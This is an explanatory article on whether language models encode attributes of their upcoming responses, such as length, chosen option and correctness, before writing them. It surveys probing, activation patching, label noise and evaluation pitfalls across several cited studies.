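# Whether language models represent attributes of their own responses before writing them, and how to test for it

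## What a model could know about a response it has not yet written

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Its developers trained it, at least at first, only to predict the next piece. Yet researchers have found that they can use the numbers inside the network, recorded after it has processed a question and before it has written anything, to predict roughly how long the whole answer will be, which option it will settle on, and whether it will be right. Some of them call this planning, and some compare it with self-awareness. Whether either term fits depends on where the information comes from and what the network does with it. Here, "awareness" means that a model has, uses or can report information about its own coming response, and implies nothing about experience.

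### From a prompt to a first word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token gets a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the model's layers revise that vector one after another. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so a 50-token prompt produces 3,200 hidden states, each with 5,120 numbers.

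Each layer performs two operations. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. Both operations add their results to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, so what an early layer computed can still be there many layers later. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) writes the perceptron's update as h ← h + MLP(h).

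After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again. If it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same prompt always produces the same response.

Each token position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last token of the prompt is the only prompt position with access to the entire prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes it the natural place for any computation that depends on the whole prompt. Most work on unwritten responses measures hidden states at this position or within a few tokens of it. These measurements are called "pre-generation" because no response token exists yet.

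Under greedy decoding, the prompt and the model's weights fix every word of the response before the model writes any of it, much as writing down 7 to the power of 100 fixes all the digits of the result before anyone calculates them. An experiment is needed only to find out whether the network has already worked out some fact about the response and holds it in a form that a simple tool can read from a single vector.

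### What counts as a response attribute

*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the first broad probing study of the subject, defines a response attribute as g(y), where y is the finished response to a prompt x and g is a rule applied to that response. For length, g counts the tokens. For the final answer to a multiple-choice question, g returns the option that the response picks after its explanation. For correctness, g compares that option with an answer key, which is not part of the response, and returns right or wrong.

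Dong and colleagues add the restriction that the first token must not reveal the attribute. If a model opens its response with "B", the hidden state at the end of the prompt must already encode "B", because the model uses that state to produce the next token. If the model instead explains its reasoning for three sentences before picking B, finding "B" in that hidden state would suggest that the state encodes more than the next token.

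### Reading a hidden state, and changing one

A probe is a small predictor that takes a hidden state as input. To build one for length, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand prompts, saves one hidden state from each before the model responds, and counts the tokens in each response. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the counts from the hidden states. A linear probe computes only w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h plus a constant. If it predicts well on prompts not used in training, the hidden states carry information about length that a linear function can extract.

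In *Where's the Plan?*, a study of how models write rhyming couplets, Ma and Rui (2026) warn that a flexible enough probe can memorise its training labels. They also point out that attention may move information into a position where no later computation uses it, and a probe would still find it there.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses information in its hidden state by changing that state. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves an internal vector from the Louvre run, uses it to overwrite the vector at the same place in the Colosseum run, and compares the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". A shift towards "Paris" means that the vector was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the two landmarks. It gives no evidence about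 anything the prompts share, such as the fact that both ask for a place. To test response length in the same way, the researcher would save a hidden state from a prompt that gets a long answer, insert it into a run that would have given a short one, and count the tokens.

Inserting a vector from a run that shows some behaviour into one that does not tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether it is necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. A swap can have no effect even if the component it disrupts normally contributes to the behaviour, because networks sometimes contain backup components that take over.

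Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state h and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The vector is usually the mean hidden state over many prompts of one kind minus the mean over prompts of another kind. For length, this would be v = mean(h before long answers) − mean(h before short answers). Steering then replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ma and Rui did this for rhymes, with 100 prompts for each of ten rhyme endings and α = 1.5, and measured how often the completed line ended in the rhyme they steered toward.

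### Why training on the next token could leave traces of later ones

During this training, the model receives a penalty at each position, called the loss, which is larger the less probable it rated the token that actually came next. A hidden state might therefore hold only what helps predict that token. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this, using GPT-J-6B, a model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to yield "New", and the question is whether it also contains "York".

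Pal and colleagues tried linear predictors, and they also transplanted the single hidden state into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model would write the original continuation. The most accurate version used a prompt prefix that they had optimised for the purpose, and at its best layers it matched the model's later tokens more than 48% of the time. For the token after the next one, a baseline that used the frequency of token pairs scored 20.1%. Accuracy for the later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer, which suggests that the model represents the two kinds of information in partly different layers.

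The figure probably overstates somewhat how much a single hidden state encodes about later tokens. In the transplant experiments, the model also received the correct intervening words, so it had already processed "New" when it had to produce "York". The test cases came only from places where GPT-J-6B had predicted the next token correctly. The experiment covered one model and a span of four tokens. Still, the linear predictors, which saw no intervening words, also beat the baseline for the token after next.

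*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why a model's hidden states might contain information about text it has not yet written. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position that is of no use there, because it will help later. Training can produce this because later positions read earlier hidden states through attention, so the loss at one position also adjusts the computation at every earlier position. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the current token, and the same features happen to be useful later.

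Myopic training tests for pre-caching by preventing the loss at one position from adjusting the computation at earlier positions. Training therefore does not reward pre-caching, though the model can still use whatever information earlier positions computed. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching contributes.

Computing values ahead of time accounted for nearly all of the model's performance on an artificial task. The model received a stream of random numbers x and usually had to return the current one, but occasionally had to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. A two-layer network does this well only if it computes each sine when the number arrives, even though the sine may not be needed later. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model had a scaled error of 0.003 and the myopic model had an error of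 1.03, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero.

The result was different for ordinary English. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in loss from context. Wu and colleagues interpret this as support for breadcrumbs in small models. They also found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models of the Pythia family, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters.

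Later work has complicated this 2024 position. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another route, which they call circuit sharing. A model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position is also computed at others, even if it isn't useful there. In tiny models that they trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss substantially, from 2.53 to 3.29, although simple grammatical features survived almost intact. They then tested which features of Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model from Google, help a linear predictor name tokens up to five places further on. Features whose removal mainly disturbed later predictions helped less than features that mattered for the immediate next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. So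 pre-caching can be necessary for good text even when it isn't the source of most of the information about later tokens that a predictor can read.

All of this concerns individual tokens a few places ahead, and in ordinary prose this look-ahead declines quickly with distance. Ma and Rui found that probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies. The range also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before the next token is relevant mainly to the next few tokens when a model generates strings from an artificial grammar, but also to much later tokens when it has to find a path through a graph.

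An attribute of a response may depend on text hundreds of tokens away, but it is much less specific than a particular word. Representing whether a request calls for a one-line fact or a tutorial helps a model choose its first word, and the same feature predicts the response's length. Such breadcrumbs, features computed for the current token that also help predict later ones, would then be enough to make length predictable, even if the model did no computation specifically for later tokens. A successful probe therefore cannot by itself show planning. To call something planning, some researchers also require that the model's representation of a later word influence the words leading up to it.

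### Five claims inside one word

To say that a model is "aware" of an attribute of its coming response can mean any of the following:

1. A probe can decode the attribute from the model's hidden state.
2. The words of the question do not predict the attribute equally well.
3. The signal is specific to this model, and another model's hidden states do not predict the attribute equally well.
4. The model uses the signal in producing the response.
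5. The model can report the attribute in words.

Suppose someone asks a model how to get candle wax out of a carpet, and the model is about to write 600 tokens. A probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicts 580, so length is decodable. But a program given only the words of the question predicts 590, because questions that begin "How do I" tend to get long answers. In that case, the researcher has learned nothing about length from the hidden state that they could not have learned from the question.

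Now suppose the program does badly. It cannot tell the wax question from "How do I spell carpet?", which gets a one-line answer, while the probe separates the two easily. The hidden state then predicts length better than the wording does. However, the hidden states of a quite different model given the same questions may predict the first model's response lengths just as accurately. In that case, the signal reflects how much explaining the question takes, which any competent reader would recognize.

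In another version of the case, the model, unlike others, has learned in training to add long safety warnings to household advice, and only its own hidden states predict the extra length. The researcher replaces the hidden state with one taken before a short answer, but the model still writes 600 tokens. Perhaps each step of the advice makes another step likely, and the mention of a hot iron triggers the warnings, without any need for the early signal. The signal would then predict the length without causing it. Ma and Rui found a real case of this in Llama-3.1-70B, where a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but patching that state had almost no effect on the rhyme.

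Information can influence a model's response without being available for the model to report. For example, replacing the length signal might shorten an answer to 40 tokens, which would show that the model uses the signal. Yet when asked beforehand how long its answer will be, the same model might say 150 tokens and then write 600. The length experiments by Dong and colleagues are consistent with this possibility, since the models' own estimates were far worse than the probes'. However, the study did not test whether the hidden states that the probes read influenced length.

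A later claim on the list does not always imply the earlier ones. Two models may share a signal and both use it, so a model can use a signal that is not specific to it. A correct report also does not establish the other four claims. A model that correctly says "about 600 tokens" may be guessing from the usual length of how-to answers, as a person who had seen only the question could.

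## Choosing the attribute and labelling the responses

To test any of the five claims, a researcher needs prompts, the hidden states the model computes for them, and a label for the attribute's value in each response. The choice of prompts, how the model generates responses and the labelling rules all affect what the researcher can conclude from a good prediction.

### Selecting prompts and responses

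The rule that the first token must not reveal the attribute applies to each response as well as to the task in general. In one of their six tasks, Dong and colleagues asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal, and used the animal as the label. They dropped any response that named the animal in its first two words. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for an explanation before the answer, and dropped responses that opened with the answer anyway.

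A weaker leak can remain after this filtering. If a model begins long tutorials with "Certainly" and short factual answers with a digit, the hidden state that produces the first token would predict length just by encoding that token. One way to check for this is to train a second predictor on only the first token of each response and measure how much better the probe does.

The mix of labels also affects what a probe's accuracy means. If a model answers 92% of questions correctly, a probe can reach 92% accuracy by always predicting "correct". Dong and colleagues kept equal numbers of each class, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy with two classes and 25% with four. Balancing discards most of the data when one outcome is rare. For example, a set of 920 right answers and 80 wrong ones shrinks from 1,000 examples to 160. Dong and colleagues left correctness out of their comparison of model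 sizes because the larger models made too few mistakes.

Accuracy on a balanced set also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary use. On the original 1,000 questions, a probe that classifies 80% of each class correctly would flag 64 of the 80 mistakes and 184 of the 920 right answers, so only about a quarter of the answers it flagged would be mistakes.

### One response, an average or a distribution

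Greedy decoding gives one response per prompt, and so one label. If a probe predicts this label, the hidden state carries information about the response the model writes under greedy decoding, but this result may reveal little about what the model usually does. For example, if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 51% and the first word of a full answer has 49%, the greedy label is always "refusal", although ordinary random sampling would give the full answer in nearly half of all runs.

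Under sampling, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the most likely ones. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, measured how much response length varies under sampling. They generated 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.8, using Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on mathematics, coding, long documents and chat. Responses typically differed from their prompt's median length by 16 to 43 tokens, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Some prompts occasionally produced far longer responses. In six examples they selected, the longest response was two to four times the median length.

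A label from a single sampled response therefore depends partly on chance. Averaging over K responses reduces the effect of chance and gives a label for the model's tendency. For correctness, this average is the success rate, the fraction of the K attempts that reach the right answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used K = 50 for small models and K = 5 for a larger one that took a lot of compute to run. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard error of the estimated success rate, √(p(1−p)/K), is 0.07 with 50 attempts and 0.22 with five.

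For length, the median is often a better summary than the mean. If 15 responses have 200 tokens and one has 1,800, the median is 200, while the mean is 300, which is not the length of any response. The median is also the best single prediction when error is measured as mean absolute error.

Other ways of combining several responses give different attributes. If a model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The right answer tends to win a majority vote if the wrong answers are all different, and to lose if they are all the same. Lugoloobi and colleagues state that greedy success is generally easier to predict than success by a vote of five, probably because its label is less noisy. Their mathematics results support this for only one of three models. For another the two are nearly tied, and for the third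 the vote is clearly easier to predict.

A distributional label records the whole spread of sampled lengths. The researcher sorts the lengths into bins and trains the probe to predict the share in each bin. This can represent a prompt that gets either a 20-token refusal or an 800-token answer, for which an average of 410 would be misleading. Dong and colleagues used only greedy labels and left distributional probing for future work. Wang and colleagues tried it for length, and it reduced the average error on Qwen from 60.7 tokens with median labels to 56.8. However, they scored both probes on predicting the median, so the result shows that distributional labels are useful for training, but not how accurately the hidden state encodes the spread itself.

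### The ceiling that sampling sets

When a model samples its responses, no pre-generation probe can be perfect, because the model computes the hidden state before making any of the random choices that shape the response. Splitting the attribute's variance into two parts gives the size of this limit.

Let g be the attribute of one sampled response to a prompt x, and let m(x) be its average over all the responses that the model might give to that prompt. Then

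Var(g) = Var(m(x)) + E[Var(g | x)].

The first term is the variance between prompts, which arises because some questions get longer answers than others. The second is the variance within prompts, which is the spread across reruns of the same question, averaged over questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same identity, the law of total variance, to separate the sources of noise in benchmark scores.

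Any pre-generation predictor is a function f(x) of the prompt, however many layers of hidden states it reads. Its average squared error is

E[(g − f(x))²] = E[Var(g | x)] + E[(m(x) − f(x))²].

The cross term is zero because, for a fixed prompt, the deviations of g from m(x) average to zero. The best possible predictor would have f(x) = m(x), which removes the second term and leaves the first. R², the share of variance that a predictor explains, is 1 − (squared error / Var(g)), so it cannot exceed Var(m(x)) / Var(g), the between-prompt share.

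Suppose that the lengths of a model's responses have a between-prompt variance of 90,000 squared tokens and a within-prompt variance of 30,000. The total variance is 120,000, so the highest possible R² is 90,000 / 120,000 = 0.75. A probe with an R² of 0.60 therefore explains 80% of the variance that can be predicted before the response begins.

Averaging the labels of K responses to each prompt raises the ceiling. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the formula for independent responses, in which the variance of the average is the between-prompt variance plus 1/K of the within-prompt variance. With K = 10, the ceiling in the example becomes 90,000 / 93,000, or 0.97. The probe is then predicting the average of ten responses, and individual responses are no more predictable than before. Greedy labels have no within-prompt variance,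 so sampling sets no ceiling for them.

Researchers can use the same formula to avoid overestimating the ceiling. With only two responses per prompt, the variance of the averages in this example would be 105,000. Treating that as the between-prompt variance would put the ceiling at 0.875, which is too high. Subtracting half of the within-prompt variance from 105,000 gives the correct between-prompt variance.

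When the attribute is correctness, a question that the model answers correctly with probability p has a within-prompt variance of p(1−p). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the averaging formula for yes-or-no labels. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a test and a 30% chance in the other half. Even a probe that identified every question's probability exactly would have an R² of only 0.375 and an AUROC of 0.81 on single responses. An AUROC of 0.78 would therefore be close to the maximum for single responses, but well below the maximum for greedy labels.

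The same limit applies to choosing between models. If two models each succeed half the time, independently of each other, someone who sees both responses can find a correct one in 75% of cases, while someone who has to pick a model beforehand succeeds in 50%. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) warns against judging choices made in advance against choices made after seeing the responses.

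Noisy labels lower a probe's score by making its training worse and by adding error to the test, and the results of Wang and colleagues separate the two effects. On Qwen, the average error was 60.7 tokens when they used the median of 16 responses as the label for both training and testing. Training on single responses but testing against the median raised it to 66.2, and testing against single responses as well raised it to 80.9. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from noise in the test labels, and about a quarter from worse training. Results on Llama had the same pattern.

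The ceiling also depends on temperature. When Wang compared the scores of pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variance came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from differences between reruns at 0.8, though the total was similar. These figures concern gaps between two models, but temperature affects probes too, so a probe may score lower in one study than in another only because the temperature was higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (2026) recommends fixing the sampling settings and reporting errors relative to the ceiling. In its experiments on length, a simple nonlinear probe came within 30% of the lowest achievable error, and more elaborate predictors were only slightly better or were worse.

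Estimating the ceiling requires several responses to the same prompt, which leaves less computation for other prompts. Wang and colleagues held the total number of training responses fixed and varied the number per prompt. For long documents on Qwen, training with distributional labels on three responses to each of about 1,263 prompts gave an error of 57.8 tokens, while a similar network trained on one response to each of 3,789 prompts had an error of 65.4 tokens. For mathematics, one response to each of as many prompts as possible worked best.

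### This response, or the model's tendency

When a model's responses are sampled, whether its next response will be correct is a different question from how often it would be correct over many runs. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) point out in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* that most probing studies predict a property of the current run. They instead trained a predictor for a property across runs, which was how likely a model is to repeat the answer it has just given.

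OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, ran ten times on each question. Each run's label was the fraction of the other usable runs that reached the same answer. If c of the n usable runs gave that answer, the label was (c − 1)/(n − 1). When seven of ten runs answer "42" and three answer "36", each "42" run gets a label of 6/9 and each "36" run gets 2/9. The label measures repetition, so if all ten runs make the same mistake, each gets a label of 1.

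Levy and colleagues then trained a copy of OLMo to predict the label from the full text of one finished run. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the labels, compared with 0.31 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 given the same text. Because the predictor was given the reasoning and the answer, this is not pre-generation prediction. A version given only the prompt reached 0.35, though it was at a disadvantage because it had to give the "42" runs and the "36" runs the same score. But adding the answer without the reasoning did not help, which suggests that the reasoning contained most of the extra information.

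Like the prompt-only version, a pre-generation probe can't detect which outcome sampling will produce. Before a sampled response begins, the hidden state can contain only the probabilities of different outcomes. If a probe puts the chance of a correct answer at 70% and the answer turns out wrong, the estimate may still have been accurate. To find out, a researcher has to sample many responses to the same prompt, or check whether about 70% of responses are correct across many prompts with that prediction. With greedy decoding, this distinction disappears because the prompt determines the response.

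### Labels that create a false signal

A probe can also score well by predicting a flaw in the labels. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) reports that the most common problem in the datasets it examines is an answer key that omits acceptable answers. Suppose a question asks for a city on the Danube and the key lists only Vienna. A model that answers "Budapest" gets the label "wrong". If the dataset contains many such questions, a probe can predict "wrong" by recognizing questions with several acceptable answers, and its score will falsely suggest that the hidden state encodes the model's upcoming mistakes. Adding details to the question until only one answer fits reduces the problem.

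Truncation causes a different error. Researchers usually limit the number of tokens a model may write. With a limit of 1,000, responses that would have run to 1,200 and 5,000 tokens get the same length label. Truncation can also distort correctness labels. If a response is cut off before its final answer and the labelling program counts it as wrong, the correctness label partly reflects length, and a probe for length would appear to predict errors.

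Dong and colleagues excluded incomplete responses and those over 1,000 tokens. Levy and colleagues allowed 8,000 tokens, which was enough for at least 98.6% of runs to reach an answer. For their repetition labels, they discarded a question if any of its runs hit the limit. They also required at least five runs from which their program could extract an answer. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but the conclusions apply to a narrower set of responses. If the hardest questions tend to get the longest responses, the remaining data will contain too few of them.

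The format of a question can also predict the label. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of 500 multiple-choice questions and 30% of 500 short-answer questions. The classes are balanced, with 500 right and 500 wrong answers, but a probe that detects only whether the prompt lists options will still be 70% accurate. Balancing right and wrong answers within each format removes this shortcut, but the topic or phrasing of the questions may still provide others.

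## Training a probe and what probes have found

Once each response has a label and each prompt has a saved hidden state, training a probe takes little time. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) report in *No Answer Needed* that training theirs took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. It is harder to make sure that a good score comes from information in the hidden state, and not from a probe that memorises or a researcher who tries many probes and reports the best one.

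### Choosing the token and the layer

Most researchers train probes on the model's activations at the prompt's last token. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) also tested earlier tokens on a reading-comprehension dataset. Probes on activations from the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing. Accuracy then rose steadily and jumped at the final tokens. Early accuracy is probably low partly because the answer options come late in such prompts, so the model hasn't processed them yet.

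It also helps if every prompt ends in the same token. The multiple-choice prompts that Ashok and May used end with "Explanation:", so the probe always reads the hidden state at a colon. Any difference between these states must come from the earlier text.

The best layer to probe is less clear. Early layers give poor results in nearly every study, but Ashok and May found that whether middle or late layers worked best depended on the task and the dataset. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes to predict whether short factual answers would be correct, and found that accuracy levelled off around the middle of the network. Researchers therefore usually train one probe per layer and compare them.

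### Linear probe or small neural network

The simplest linear probe uses a difference of means. To predict correctness, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues averaged the hidden states before right answers (μ₁) and before wrong answers (μ₀). The direction from wrong to right is w = μ₁ − μ₀, and a new hidden state h gets a score for how far it lies along that direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

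score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖.

If hidden states had only two numbers, right answers might average (3, 1) and wrong answers (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1), and a new state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, on the side of the right answers. Its second number has no effect because that number has the same average for right and wrong answers. Such a probe can't easily memorise individual prompts, and it needs few examples. Scores were already robust with 160 training questions, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of 48,540.

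A small neural network used as a probe can find information that a linear probe can't. Suppose a model writes long answers when a prompt has exactly one of two features, and short answers when the prompt has both or neither. A linear probe can't separate these cases, but a network with a few hidden units can. The same flexibility also lets the network memorise its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector. For comparison, they created a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared, so a probe could get it right only by memorising the tag.

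A linear probe predicted the true part of speech 97.2% of the time and the random tag 71.2% of the time. A network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between these scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech. With only 10 hidden units, the network still predicted the true part of speech 97.2% of the time, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points. Dropout, which randomly disables some units during training and is the usual way to restrain a network, did not reliably raise selectivity.

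Selectivity can also affect which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer had this small advantage because its vectors made the word itself easier to recognize.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. The paper's method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same study suggested the opposite. If a vector clearly encodes which word it belongs to, any labelling of words is easier to learn from it, so low selectivity can be partly due to the vectors.

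### Keeping the test set out of the choices

The researcher divides the prompts into three parts. They fit the probe's weights on the training part, choose the layer and probe size using the validation part, and report the score on the test part. All versions of the same prompt have to go into the same part, or the probe can succeed on the test because it memorized a near-copy.

Choosing the layer on the test set inflates the score even if no probe has learned anything. With 32 layers and 11 probe sizes, there are 352 probes to compare. On 200 test questions with two balanced classes, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If all 352 probes guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers contain similar vectors and their probes make similar mistakes.

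Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided the problem by reserving 10,000 trivia questions for choosing the layer. With less data, a researcher can use cross-validation, which splits the training questions into several folds and tests a probe on each fold after training it on the others. The researcher then chooses the layer with the best average score, without using the test questions.

### Shuffled labels

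A control task like Hewitt and Liang's works only with items that recur, as words do. Most prompts occur only once in a dataset, so a probe can't memorise a prompt's random label in training and then apply it in the test. Researchers can still check their procedure by shuffling the labels among the prompts and repeating every step, including the choice of layer. The result should be no better than guessing. In the example where the best of 352 independent probes is chosen on the test set, the shuffled run would also reach about 60%, which would reveal the error.

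*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) gives a measure suited to numerical attributes such as length. The study shuffles the target values ten times, averages the resulting errors, and computes 1 − (real error / shuffled error). A score of zero means the real labels were no easier to predict than shuffled ones. A length probe with an average error of 60 tokens, against 150 with shuffled labels, would score 0.6.

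If the hidden states fall into groups, a control task closer to the original is possible. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well only by recognizing position. One control measures how much a probe can gain from position by giving all states at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper compares probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes trained on real labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

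A probe for a response attribute can have high selectivity, meaning it does much better on real labels than on shuffled ones, just by detecting the prompt's wording. Shuffling breaks every link between a prompt and its label, including the link through wording, so a length probe that detects only "How do I" questions would easily beat its shuffled control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI systems, says high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property, but this is too weak a test for response attributes.

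### Six attributes of a coming response

Dong and colleagues tested the widest range, with six attributes sorted into three groups. They took prompts for each attribute from two datasets.

| Group | Attribute | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Number of tokens in the response | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Structure | Number of steps in a mathematical solution | GSM8K, MATH |
| Content | Animal introduced in a story | TinyStories, ROCStories |
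| Content | Option chosen after an explanation | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Behaviour | Whether the chosen option is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Behaviour | Whether the model's verdict on a statement matches the facts | CREAK, FEVER |

Dong and colleagues call the fifth attribute "answer confidence", but its label is whether the answer is correct. For the sixth attribute, the model had to discuss a claim, such as that Warner Bros. made *The Wizard of Oz*, in one sentence and then either support it or say it was unsure.

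The experiments used four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, along with their base versions, which were not trained to follow instructions. The base models' prompts included worked examples to show the format. Each probe was a network with one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units.

Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models, and more weakly but still positively for the base models. On the four classification tasks, the probes did clearly better than guessing for both kinds of model. Dong and colleagues infer that models learn to represent content and behaviour in their original training, but also need the later training on instructions to represent structure. Another possible reason for the weaker correlations is that the base models were imitating a few examples, which may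 have made their responses harder to predict.

When Dong and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other for the same attribute, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. This means the probes had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But a probe that only detected, for example, that a request needs a long explanation would also transfer from UltraChat to AlpacaEval, so transfer can't show that the probes detect the model's own plans.

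Accuracy stopped improving at around 8 hidden units for behaviour, 16 for structure and 32 for content, so small probes were enough. Structure was easiest to predict from the middle layers and content from the late ones, while behaviour was about equally predictable from all but the first few layers.

Larger models gave better results within each of four families, whose largest models had 70 or 72 billion parameters. The comparison covered only response length and choice of animal. Size did not predict how models from different families ranked.

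Dong and colleagues also applied their probes for the choice of animal and for correctness at evenly spaced points during the response. The probes' accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan and then attends to local wording, and that the accumulated text later makes the outcome clearer.

The training data may offer a more ordinary explanation for some of this pattern. Besides hidden states from the end of the prompt, it included examples from responses cut off several tokens before the revealing word, such as the animal's name. The probes therefore had examples from the beginning of responses and from shortly before the answer, but perhaps few from in between. A probe usually does worse on states unlike those in its training data, so accuracy could fall in the middle even if the information were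 still there.

These added examples also make the main scores harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues kept each one in the same part of the data as the response it came from, which implies that the test set contained some of them too. For mathematical solutions, the label was the number of steps remaining. If the length labels worked the same way, a response cut off near its end would have a label of only a few tokens. In the extreme case where half the test examples were cut off near the end, a probe that could only tell the start of a response from its end would reach a rank correlation of 0.87, with no information about how long any complete response would be. The real effect depends on the share of such examples. Scores for hidden states at the end of the prompt alone would show how well the probe predicts the length of complete responses.

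The choice of layer and probe size raises a similar doubt. Dong and colleagues divided their data 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets, searched over all layers and sizes, and report "the test scores for the best hyperparameters". "Best" could mean best on the validation set, which would be sound practice, or best on the test set, which would inflate the scores. Selection alone probably did not produce the strong correlations for length, but it matters more for classification results only slightly above chance. They leave the question of causation for later work.

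### Predicting behaviour well enough to stop early

Ashok and May wanted to avoid generating a model's written reasoning when a probe can already predict the answer it will lead to. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last prompt token, in layer 18 of 32. The probes predicted the model's eventual answer on 27 datasets, which covered multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking.

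A probe that always made a prediction would make too many mistakes on the harder datasets, so Ashok and May let it abstain. Their method draws on conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set limits on error. They used a validation set to look for the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions matched the model's eventual answer. When the probe's confidence on a new question reached this threshold, its prediction replaced the model's answer. Otherwise, the model wrote its explanation and answered as usual.

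This saved 65% of the computation on average, but only 4.7% on the least favourable dataset. The accuracy of the answers rose slightly on average and fell by at most 1.34 percentage points. Ashok and May attribute the improvement to the probe's mistakes, which tended to occur on questions that the model also got wrong. If such a question has two possible answers, a probe that mispredicts the model's answer gives the correct one. When they trained the probes on other datasets for the same type of task, the average saving was 81% and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points.

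They also predicted several kinds of behaviour that have nothing to do with picking a category:

- Whether the model would decline to answer. The probe was confident on 15% of prompts in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, 44% in another, and 83% in a set of harmful and harmless requests. More than 90% of these predictions were right.
- Whether the response would break a required format, either exactly three numbered points or a data structure with specified fields. The data structure was harder. On one of three datasets the probe abstained every time, and on another its accuracy was only 84%.
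- Whether the model would express low confidence, or assign low probability to its own words. The probe typically made a prediction for only about 4% of prompts.

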